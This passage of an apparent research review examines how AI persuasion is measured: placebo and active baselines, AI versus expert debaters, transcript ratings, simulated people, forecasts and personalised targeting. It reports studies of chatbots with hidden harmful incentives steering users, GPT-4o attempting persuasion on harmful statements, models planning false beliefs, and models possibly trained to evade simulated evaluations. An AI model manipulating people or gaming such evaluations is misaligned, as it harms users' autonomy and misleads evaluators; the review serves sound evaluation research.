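| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
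| Leading AI models | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could then practise against the AI, study their own transcripts, and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which was within the range of chance.

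In the second experiment, the researchers also limited some of the AI models to human speed and reply length. These models took about 92 seconds to reply and averaged 55 words, while the unrestricted ones wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted models did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted models beat the debaters by 4.1 points.

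Both comparisons are fair, but they suit different decisions. A campaign choosing between hiring canvassers and running a chatbot should look at the unrestricted AI, because nobody would slow the chatbot down in practice. The restricted AI is the better comparison for finding out whether AI has discovered a better way to argue, and its results give no sign that it has. The researchers attribute the AI's lead to the volume of information it delivers, since the restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. That is plausible, but the restriction changed length, delay and number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

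The human baseline also depended on the rules of the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign's staff could paste in prepared answers, which might narrow the gap between human and AI persuaders.

Without the placebo chat, the AI's 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters would not have shown whether those debaters persuaded anyone. The placebo also helps interpret the follow-up survey of September 2026, which reached 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio of the two effects grew from less than 2 to nearly 5, because dividing by a number close to zero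 gives a large and unreliable result.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the placebo chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is the ratio of the two increases. The ratio of the total amounts given is smaller whenever the control group gives anything. If the control group had given 30 pence on average, for example, the other two groups would have given about 51 and 37 pence, a ratio of 1.4. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

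### Advertisements and rival models

Political campaigns buy advertisements more often than they hire champion debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign videos, with a placebo group that watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points over the placebo, and the campaign video raised it by 14.

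In a second comparison, on the minimum wage, the campaign video appeared as a blank page. The researchers moved the affected participants into the placebo group and instead used an estimate of the video's effect from one of their earlier experiments. They reweighted it to match the new participants on ten recorded characteristics, which lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This is weaker evidence than the immigration result because participants in the two experiments may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

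The campaign videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. So the experiment shows that a whole chat was more persuasive than a whole advertisement, but not that AI writes better arguments. A campaign would also need to know how many voters would agree to chat, and at what cost.

In a second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, Chen and colleagues compared four models with a common placebo group. They told each model either simply to persuade or to persuade by relying on information. The chatbots always argued against the participant's starting view instead of for a random side, so the placebo group was also needed to account for regression to the mean.

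| Model | Effect with plain instruction | Effect with information instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The figures are percentage points, with standard errors of about 2 to 5 points. Claude came first overall and Grok last. They also came first and last on most measures in the first experiment, which tested an earlier Claude model and the same Grok 4. But GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the other. The ranking therefore depends on the instruction, and a developer who tried only one could have reported GPT-5 as either the most persuasive of the four models or the least.

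All four models shared a placebo group, so its answers cancel when one model's effect is subtracted from another's. A slight flaw in the placebo would therefore change all four effects by the same amount and leave the models' ranking unchanged. Google DeepMind used different cards in each of its three domains, so the card groups' answers don't cancel when a reader compares finance with health.

### Deliberation as a standard

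None of these baselines shows whether the influence was good for people. Hewitt and colleagues tried to add a standard for judging that by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey them again. The researchers argue that people can accept deliberative polling as a legitimate way to change minds even if they disagree about which way minds should change.

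Researchers took the average opinion change on 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, then measured the change on the same proposals after people chatted with six models. The models were instructed to act as discussion partners and given no side to argue. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats, and the association was statistically significant for questions on both national politics and AI. The researchers found no sign of this association among people who had chatted about travel.

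The polls narrowed the gap in opinion between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chats left it about the same. The spread of opinions grew slightly after the chats, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but did not test this.

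The travel chats supplied the counterfactual. The polls were not a control group, because nobody randomly assigned people to a poll or a chat, and the polls took place years earlier with different participants. They supplied only a pattern to compare the results with, and that pattern concerns direction more than size. A model that moved opinion three times as far as the polls did on every proposal would match it perfectly.

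Matching the polls is also weak evidence that a chatbot persuaded people fairly, because it could push them in the same direction as a balanced discussion by inventing statistics. As the researchers acknowledge, departing from the polls isn't necessarily a fault either, because a chatbot might offer relevant facts that the briefing materials lacked. The polls also go out of date quickly. The team left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A mismatch is best treated as a reason to read the transcripts, especially if opinion moved in a direction that benefits the model's developer.

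### When one baseline is not enough

Information cards, neutral assistants and human persuaders are active baselines, meaning that they can change the outcome themselves. One argument for using them is that people who don't consult a chatbot usually read a leaflet, search the web or ask a friend instead. On this view, a chatbot does harm only if it leaves people worse off than those sources would have. Comparing an AI with an active baseline also avoids crediting it with effects that any source of information would have.

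The argument against an active baseline is that it can hide influence. A chatbot that influences 20 people in 100 will appear harmless beside a leaflet that also influences 20. If the leaflet is one-sided or misleading, matching its influence is not reassuring. A developer who wants a low score can get one by making the leaflet more persuasive. The argument from realism holds only if the evaluator knows what the chatbot will replace, which researchers have barely begun to measure.

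An active baseline is therefore enough on its own only when the decision is between the two things compared, such as two sets of instructions for the same assistant. A placebo conversation is enough when the question is whether discussing a topic with the model influences people at all. An evaluator needs both comparisons to claim that a model has a large influence and that this influence exceeds what people already encounter. The evaluator also needs both to interpret a null result against an active baseline, or to compare domains whose baselines differ.

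Adding the second baseline doesn't have to double the cost, because one placebo group can serve many comparisons. In the first two experiments with expert persuaders, 1,547 of the 13,644 conversations were placebo chats, which served as the baseline for two AI conditions and four groups of humans.

Developers who test each new model only against its predecessor especially need a fixed baseline. If each of five releases sways 2 more people in 100 than the one before, all five may pass a test too small to detect a 2-point difference, even though the fifth sways 10 more people in 100 than the original model.

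## Can ratings, simulations or forecasts stand in for tests on people?

Detecting an effect as small as Model A's 4 points takes about 2,300 people per group, and a developer with many topics and frequent releases would have to pay for such trials repeatedly. Cheaper options are to have a judge rate the model's conversations, let the model talk to a simulated person, or ask another model to forecast how people would respond. None of these methods compares people who had the chat with people who didn't, so their scores can replace a trial's measure of influence only if someone has shown that they track it.

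### Rating the transcript

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) checked ratings of transcripts against changes in people's beliefs. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person picked an everyday question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For example, someone who picked the question of whether to start investing might rate the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial. They then had five to ten exchanges with the chatbot and rated the statement again.

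The chatbot randomly received a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one, or none. It worked either with or without the person's profile, which made six conditions. The incentives concerned dependence on AI, overwork, data sharing, spending and the spread of the system designer's views. For spending, the harmful version steered people towards premium products and the prosocial version pointed out cheaper options.

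Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every transcript, using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, and compared the scores with how much each person's belief changed. Correlations between belief change and the scores for deception, manipulative strategies and unfairness ranged from about −0.05 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that detecting manipulative language and predicting its effect are different tasks. A detector can flag heavy pressure that changes nobody's belief and miss subtle steering that does. Google DeepMind's study likewise found that the frequency of manipulative techniques was a poor predictor of influence.

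These results don't show that the tactics are harmless. The size of a change is the same whether people moved towards or away from the chatbot's goal, and it includes noise in the ratings. If most of the variation is noise, even a perfect detector of influence will correlate only weakly with the size of the change. As with Gemini's appeals to fear, the chatbot may also have used its tactics mostly on people who were resisting. Comparing the six randomised groups would avoid these problems, but the paper doesn't report the average change in each.

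GPT-4o's general rating of persuasiveness, from 1 to 5, was the only score that tracked belief change, but the correlation of 0.137 is too weak to rank conversations. If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, the higher-rated of two conversations would have produced the larger change only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants also rated the chatbot's persuasiveness, but the paper doesn't compare their ratings with how much their beliefs changed, so it can't show whether people know when a chatbot has persuaded them.

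### Forecasting how far each person will move

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to forecast each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. They subtracted the first rating from each forecast to get a predicted change. The average actual change was 3.3 points.

| Forecasting model | Correlation with actual change | Average predicted change | Typical error (root mean square) |
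|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 21.3 |

GPT-4o underestimated how far people move, Gemini and Llama overestimated it, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right on average. Giving the models each person's profile made DeepSeek underestimate as well but otherwise changed little. The paper's abstract nonetheless reports that models systematically underestimate how far people move.

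Correlations of about 0.4 look like evidence that the models can see persuasion happening in a transcript. But regression to the mean could produce similar figures. Suppose a forecaster ignores the conversation and predicts the same final rating, say 50, for everyone. It then predicts a fall for people who started high and a rise for people who started low, which is what noisy ratings tend to do anyway. If first and final ratings vary equally and have a correlation of r with each other, the forecaster's predicted changes will correlate with the actual ones at

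√((1 − r) / 2)

If r is 0.7, this is 0.39. The paper reports neither r nor a forecast based on the first rating alone, so it is unclear how much the conversations improved the models' forecasts.

The size of the errors is another reason for caution. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change of 3.3 points for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22. GPT-4o's typical error was about two points lower than that, and Llama's was barely lower.

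Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not measure influence, because the before-and-after change it predicts includes drift and noise.

### Asking after every message

A before-and-after rating can't show when in a conversation someone changed their mind. *PersuasionTrace*, the system described in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asks people to rate the same statement after each of the chatbot's messages. Participants fell into two clusters based on how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one cluster ended an average of 4 points closer to the chatbot's side. The 40 people in the other ended an average of 44 points closer, moving mostly early in the conversation and then drifting partway back.

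Regression to the mean could account for some of the early movement. The chatbot supported the statement when a person's first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise, so the second rating would tend to move in the chatbot's direction even if the opening argument had no effect. This can't explain most of a 44-point shift, but it could exaggerate the effect of the first message. An evaluator can check by tracking a placebo group's ratings in the same way and subtracting their changes from the treated group's.

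Repeated questions may also change the answers because, as the paper acknowledges, people who keep reporting a number may be inclined to stick to it. Evaluators could measure this effect by randomly assigning some participants to be asked only at the start and end. Tracing therefore can't replace a controlled trial, though it can add detail to one. It also provides data on how real people's beliefs move, which researchers can use to test simulated people.

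### Simulated people

In many persuasion tests, a second AI model plays the person being persuaded. OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, has one model try to get another to donate money. These tests are cheap and can cover topics on which persuading real people would be wrong, but they measure how a model affects another model rather than a person.

*PersuasionTrace* tested simulated people with a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. When an ordinary language model was told to play a person, this persuader ranked second of six, and the other five were leading models. It ranked first when the simulated person was also given a description of how its beliefs were connected. In one example, about whether governments should be allowed to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left a simulated person's belief at about 3 out of 100, while repetition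 raised it from 3 to 92.

The researchers then built a different simulated person, which stores its beliefs as a network of linked probabilities and updates them after each argument. The useless persuader came last against this one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than it had against the other two. A developer could therefore change the ranking of its models by changing the simulated person.

The network seems more realistic than the ordinary simulations, but the evidence for that is limited. Part of it is a rating by another language model, which scored how human-like the conversations were. The network's got 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people's and about 64 for the ordinary simulations'. A stricter test compared each simulation's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar ones. The average errors of all three simulations were almost the same, between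 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also reports no trial of the useless persuader on people, so although it is reasonable to assume that bare repetition would do badly, we don't know how badly.

A simulated target can also make a persuader look weaker than it is. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* tested humans and o3 on a rational program that chose between three policies and responded only to facts relevant to its assigned values. When persuaders had to find out the program's information and values, humans succeeded 29% of the time and o3 only 6%, no better than revealing facts at random. But when people took the program's place, o3 did better than the human persuaders, although the difference was clear only when persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted. The program may work well as a test of reasoning about other minds, which is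 what it was designed for, but using it as a stand-in for the public would have made o3 look harmless.

### Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Researchers often validate simulated people by checking that their answers resemble real people's. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). In studies the models had not seen, the best model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before this training.

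A simulation that matches people's answers more closely doesn't guarantee a better estimate of influence, because influence is a difference between two groups. Suppose 60% of people reject a statement without a chat and 64% after one. A simulation that gives 70% and 74% is off by ten points for both groups but gets the four-point effect exactly right. A simulation that gives 62% for both groups is off by only two points for each but shows no effect.

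Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate 59,508 real participants in 62 countries, in an experiment on 11 messages about climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as standard regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions. Across countries, the accuracy of the simulated answers had almost no relationship to the accuracy of the estimated effects.

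Choosing the most realistic simulation can make estimates of causal effects less accurate. Li and Ji picked prompts using only the control group, as an evaluator with no data on treated people would have to. The prompt that best reproduced individual answers showed the model examples from similar people. It increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of effects on environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44.

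Errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. The models' answers seem to exaggerate how much people act on their beliefs. An evaluator who used such a simulation to study donations or votes could mistake a change in opinion for a change in behaviour.

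Li and Ji used small models that are now well behind the best, and newer models may make smaller errors. But the subtraction problem remains however good the model is, so an evaluator still has to check the estimated effect itself.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

A model can also forecast the effect directly. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments and predicted the effects by comparing the simulated groups. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

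Correlation shows whether a forecaster ranks effects correctly, but not whether it gets their size right. A forecast that doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1. Accuracy can vary greatly between models. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of a large study of emotions and gender. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts, but 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

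The newest test measures the size of the errors. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, but its average error was 0.098 because a few papers produced much larger errors. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave 80% ranges, which contained the result about 80% of the time and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

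These are forecasts of influence because each concerns the difference between groups, unlike a forecast of one person's next answer. They are accurate enough to help decide which trials to run. Model B's 15-point effect is about 0.3 standard deviations, three times Astra's average error, so a forecast that accurate would probably detect it. Model A's effect is about 0.08 standard deviations, less than the average error.

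Forecasts might also be less accurate for manipulation. Vivalt's forecasters could draw on decades of research into similar economic programmes. An evaluator wants to know whether a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, and past experiments contain no examples of that.

### Willingness to persuade and planning to deceive

Some tests avoid the problem by measuring something other than influence. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which scores whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. An attempt is any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

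Kowal and colleagues argue that a failed attempt at persuasion can still reveal a danger. An argument for joining a terrorist group might fail on one person but work on someone more vulnerable, and a model can cheaply produce such arguments for millions of people. Trying to persuade real people of such things in an experiment would be unethical, and the researchers don't trust simulated people to show who would be convinced.

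In the test, a model is told to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and also judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade. Its judgements agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time. It could not reliably grade how hard a model was trying on a 100-point scale, so the researchers used a yes-or-no score. When GPT-4o was itself the model being tested, it tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases on the most harmful statements, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

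A simulated user is easier to defend here because the test measures only what the model writes. The choice of model to play the user still made some difference. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user, GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts on the most harmful statements rose from 64% to 71%, as scored by the same judge. The score measures propensity, specifically willingness to follow an instruction to persuade. It doesn't show how often a model would try to persuade people without being instructed to, or how many people it would convince.

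*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can plan what others will come to believe. Psychologists traditionally study this kind of reasoning by telling a story and asking questions. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the new test, NCP-ExploreToM, the model has to create the false belief itself. For example, it could let Sally see the marble in the basket, send her out of the room, and then move it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several goals at once.

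GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. All the models, like the humans, succeeded less often at creating false beliefs than true ones. The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story, to see whether answering them correctly predicted success at acting. Of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 passed 338 by answering and 350 by acting, including 62 that it passed only by answering and 74 that it passed only by acting. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model which fails the questions would also fail to carry out the plan.

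This test goes beyond question answering, but the beliefs it changes belong to scripted characters. A program works out what each character believes from what that character has seen, and the characters always go where the model sends them. Real people can refuse, get suspicious or hear things from others. The test measures a skill that could be useful for deception, without changing any human's beliefs.

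### When a substitute is good enough

Simulations can safely add to a trial even if they are inaccurate. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) finds simulated participants unreliable as replacements for people, and mainly studies how to combine their answers with human ones. In its simplest form, the method corrects a large set of predictions with a smaller randomised trial:

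corrected effect = predicted effect in the large set + (observed effect in the trial − predicted effect in the trial)

Suppose a model predicts that a chatbot will move 10,000 people by 10 points on average. For a trial of 1,000 people drawn at random from the same population, the model predicts 9 points, but the observed effect is 4. The corrected estimate is 10 + (4 − 9), or 5 points. The correction removes the model's bias on average, however large it is. The predictions make the estimate more precise only if they track real answers well enough, and van Loon and Kanopka work out when they do.

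Replacing people altogether requires stronger evidence. An evaluator would need the effects of several AI models on several topics, each measured against a randomised control group, and would adjust the substitute until it reproduced them. The substitute would then have to predict the effects of a model released later, on topics not used in the adjustment. If the topics were old, it could do well by repeating results it had been adjusted to match. Predicting the effects of new models is also its most important use. The substitute should also beat a simple guess, such as assuming that the new model will have the same effect as the previous one.

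A handful of comparisons isn't enough to show that a substitute's scores track measured effects. With ten combinations of model and topic, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, even if every effect was measured perfectly. None of the ratings or simulated targets described above has passed a test of this kind for AI persuasion.

An uncalibrated substitute is still useful for deciding what to test on people, as long as evaluators don't skip those tests because a model scores low. Calibration can also become invalid if a developer trains a model to score low on a simulated person, because the model may learn manipulation that the simulation doesn't detect. The evaluator will need new human data to find out whether it has.

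## Does knowing a person help a model to change their mind?

A chatbot could use predictions about people to choose whom to try to persuade or which arguments to use. How much this helps depends on what it can predict, because a model that predicts people's opinions well may still be unable to predict which people will respond to which arguments.

### Four kinds of people

Marketers have names for the four kinds of people described earlier. "Sure things" agree with or without the message, and "lost causes" never agree. "Persuadables" agree only if they get the message, and "sleeping dogs" agree only if they don't.

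Uplift modelling tries to find the persuadables and avoid the sleeping dogs. For people with a given profile x, it estimates how much the message changes the probability of agreeing:

uplift(x) = P(agree | message, x) − P(agree | no message, x)

A forecast of opinion supplies only the second of these probabilities. Imagine a campaign for a new tram line whose chatbot has time for 100 conversations, in a town with four groups of 100 people. The chat can win over 20 parents, turns six drivers against the tram, and changes nobody else:

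| Group | Support without a chat | Support after a chat | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus passengers | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Students | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Parents | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Drivers | 10% | 4% | −6 points |

Suppose the chatbot knows what opinion each person would hold without a chat. It might approach the bus passengers because they are the most likely to be supporters, the students because an evenly split group seems open to persuasion, or the drivers because they are the strongest opponents. None of these rules reaches anyone who can be won over, and approaching the drivers loses support.

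To find the parents, the campaign needs a trial that randomly assigns who gets the chat, with enough people of each profile. With 1,000 people in each arm, the standard error of the average effect on a yes-or-no answer is about 2 points. If the campaign splits them into ten profiles of equal size, the standard error for each profile is about 7 points. The campaign could therefore measure the average effect well and still know little about who is persuadable.

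Companies that try to stop customers leaving usually forecast who is most likely to leave and offer those customers an incentive to stay. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) combined two field experiments with machine learning and found that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best ones to target. Choosing customers by their estimated response to the offer, regardless of their risk of leaving, worked significantly better. A company could therefore forecast departures accurately and still spend money on the wrong customers.

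It could also make things worse. The analytics company Stochastic Solutions points out that customers likely to leave are often dissatisfied and stay mainly out of lethargy, so a call meant to keep them can prompt them to go. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work* describes research by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher in which retention campaigns often had the opposite of the intended effect.

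Opinions can still be a useful clue to who will change their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments on 76,977 British adults, in which chatbots argued for a political position. The average version moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start, perhaps because they had more room to move. A chatbot that could identify and target likely opponents might therefore have a larger average effect without arguing any better. In the tram example, it would target the drivers. A trial on the topic in question is needed to show whether opinion is a good guide to uplift.

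### Matching the message to the person

Most experiments on personalised persuasion assign people at random, so the model cannot choose whom it talks to, and test whether it persuades them better when it knows about them. Personal data can help only if people differ in which message persuades them most. If one argument shifts everybody's opinion by 5 points and another shifts it by 3, the model does best by giving everybody the first argument, whatever it knows about them.

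Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, looked for such differences before trying to use them. They showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They then trained a machine-learning model on the measured effects to identify which advertisement worked best on which kind of person. In a second phase, with over 5,000 people, they compared the advertisements this model chose with the single best advertisement from the first phase and with a random one.

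According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing each person's advertisement by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more attributes, up to four, added no benefit, and the advantage of targeting varied a lot between the two policies. Because the baseline was already a strong message, this is good evidence that forecasting people's responses can raise influence. But the forecasts came from a large trial of the same advertisements, and a person's party is very little to know about them.

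A language model could try to guess what will appeal to a person instead of relying on the trial. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 people in the United States. Some people got a generic message. Others got one tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion and party, or one tailored to attributes they didn't have. A control group got no message.

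| Message | Average effect compared with no message (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's own attributes | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 |

Correct tailoring appears to help by 1.7 points compared with the mismatched messages and to hurt by 1.4 points compared with the generic ones. Chance could explain either difference, but whether the estimate is positive or negative depends on the baseline. The generic messages clearly beat the mismatched ones, so a study that compares matched messages only with mismatched ones may be measuring the harm done by mismatching. The first two Facebook personality campaigns of 2017 made only that comparison.

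Giving GPT-4 more attributes made no clear difference either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off.

### When people rate the message themselves

Other experiments had more favourable results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit people's personality, politics or moral values. Across seven small studies, the matched messages tended to do better on measures such as rated persuasiveness and willingness to pay. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) similarly found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when they matched their personality.

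Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from personalisation because they used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological traits, and because GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that better personalisation might work, but pointed out that political campaigns actually have demographic data, and that their experiment had measured attitudes directly, unlike several of the studies their critics cited.

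People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. A model that correctly guesses what someone already believes can write a message they will agree with and rate highly, which shows skill at prediction rather than influence. Reactions to a chatbot can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes charity experiments in which changing an agent's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

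### The debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the debate experiment mentioned earlier, reports the best-known result in favour of personalisation. The researchers randomly assigned 900 people to debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

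With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no such information. This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Odds ratios multiply, so the published estimates allow the two to be separated:

1.22 (GPT-4 instead of a human) × 1.49 (personal data for GPT-4) ≈ 1.81

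Only the odds ratio of 1.49 measures the effect of knowing the person. The original article reported that this effect was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 128% increase. With 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the profile was useless or very valuable.

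The study also had no group that skipped the debate. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been told to argue. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from hardening people's views less rather than from persuading them. Human opponents who received the same six facts did no better than those who didn't, although they had little time to use the facts.

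### What a file on the user adds

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were large enough to measure a small benefit from personalisation. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot had information about the person. This always included the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and in later experiments it also included facts such as age, party and trust in AI. The researchers tried putting the information in the chatbot's instructions, training the chatbot on conversations that included it, and using it to select replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. By comparison, telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

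Personalisation added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect of 9.4. The comparison was fair, since both groups talked to chatbots that were trying to persuade them. But the "unpersonalised" chatbot could still learn about each person from what they wrote over an average of seven turns. The result therefore measures the added effect of giving a chatbot information about someone before the conversation starts, not the effect of everything it can learn about them.

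These political experiments disagree much less than they appear to once you account for their precision. The 95% confidence interval for Hackenburg and Margetts' comparison of tailored and generic messages, calculated from the P value, runs from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, which includes 0.43. The corrected interval for GPT-4's debates also includes a small benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the Polish election experiment, telling the chatbot not to adapt to the person made no clear difference.

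Personal information may matter more when people are making decisions about their own lives. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, personalisation raised the rate of reconsidering a decision from 35.0% with assistants that didn't use the participant's context to 59.2% with one that did. People felt more influenced by the personalised assistant, but they didn't trust or like it more.

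The larger effect may arise because personal facts are relevant to personal decisions. A bad knee is a good reason to choose different running shoes, but someone's age is not much of a reason to support NATO. If so, some of this influence may be better advice, and an evaluator would have to read the conversations to find out.

Personalisation can also backfire at first. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to an AI model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had their answers to a long questionnaire, another had access to earlier conversations, and a third had neither. After the first session, people were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take advice from either personalised version.

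But on the first day, the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. It differed from the third version only in its instructions on how to personalise replies, so at least in that group the instructions must have caused the drop. The gap between the questionnaire version and the unpersonalised one narrowed over the week. The study measured disclosure, attitudes to AI and reliance on advice, not whether the model could move people towards a chosen belief.

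*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 people on a fictional task they had no prior knowledge of or opinions about. An AI assistant was more likely than an expert to persuade them, even when it did not tailor its messages. The paper recommends that experiments always include an untailored assistant, because otherwise researchers will attribute to personalisation persuasion that would have happened without it.

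### Steering choices in simple games

Prediction had a larger effect in games where a program controlled what people experienced instead of arguing with them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer this simulated player towards a goal, and had it play against real people.

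In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary had to make 25 rewards available on each square, but could decide when. It offered rewards on its target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when she was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time.

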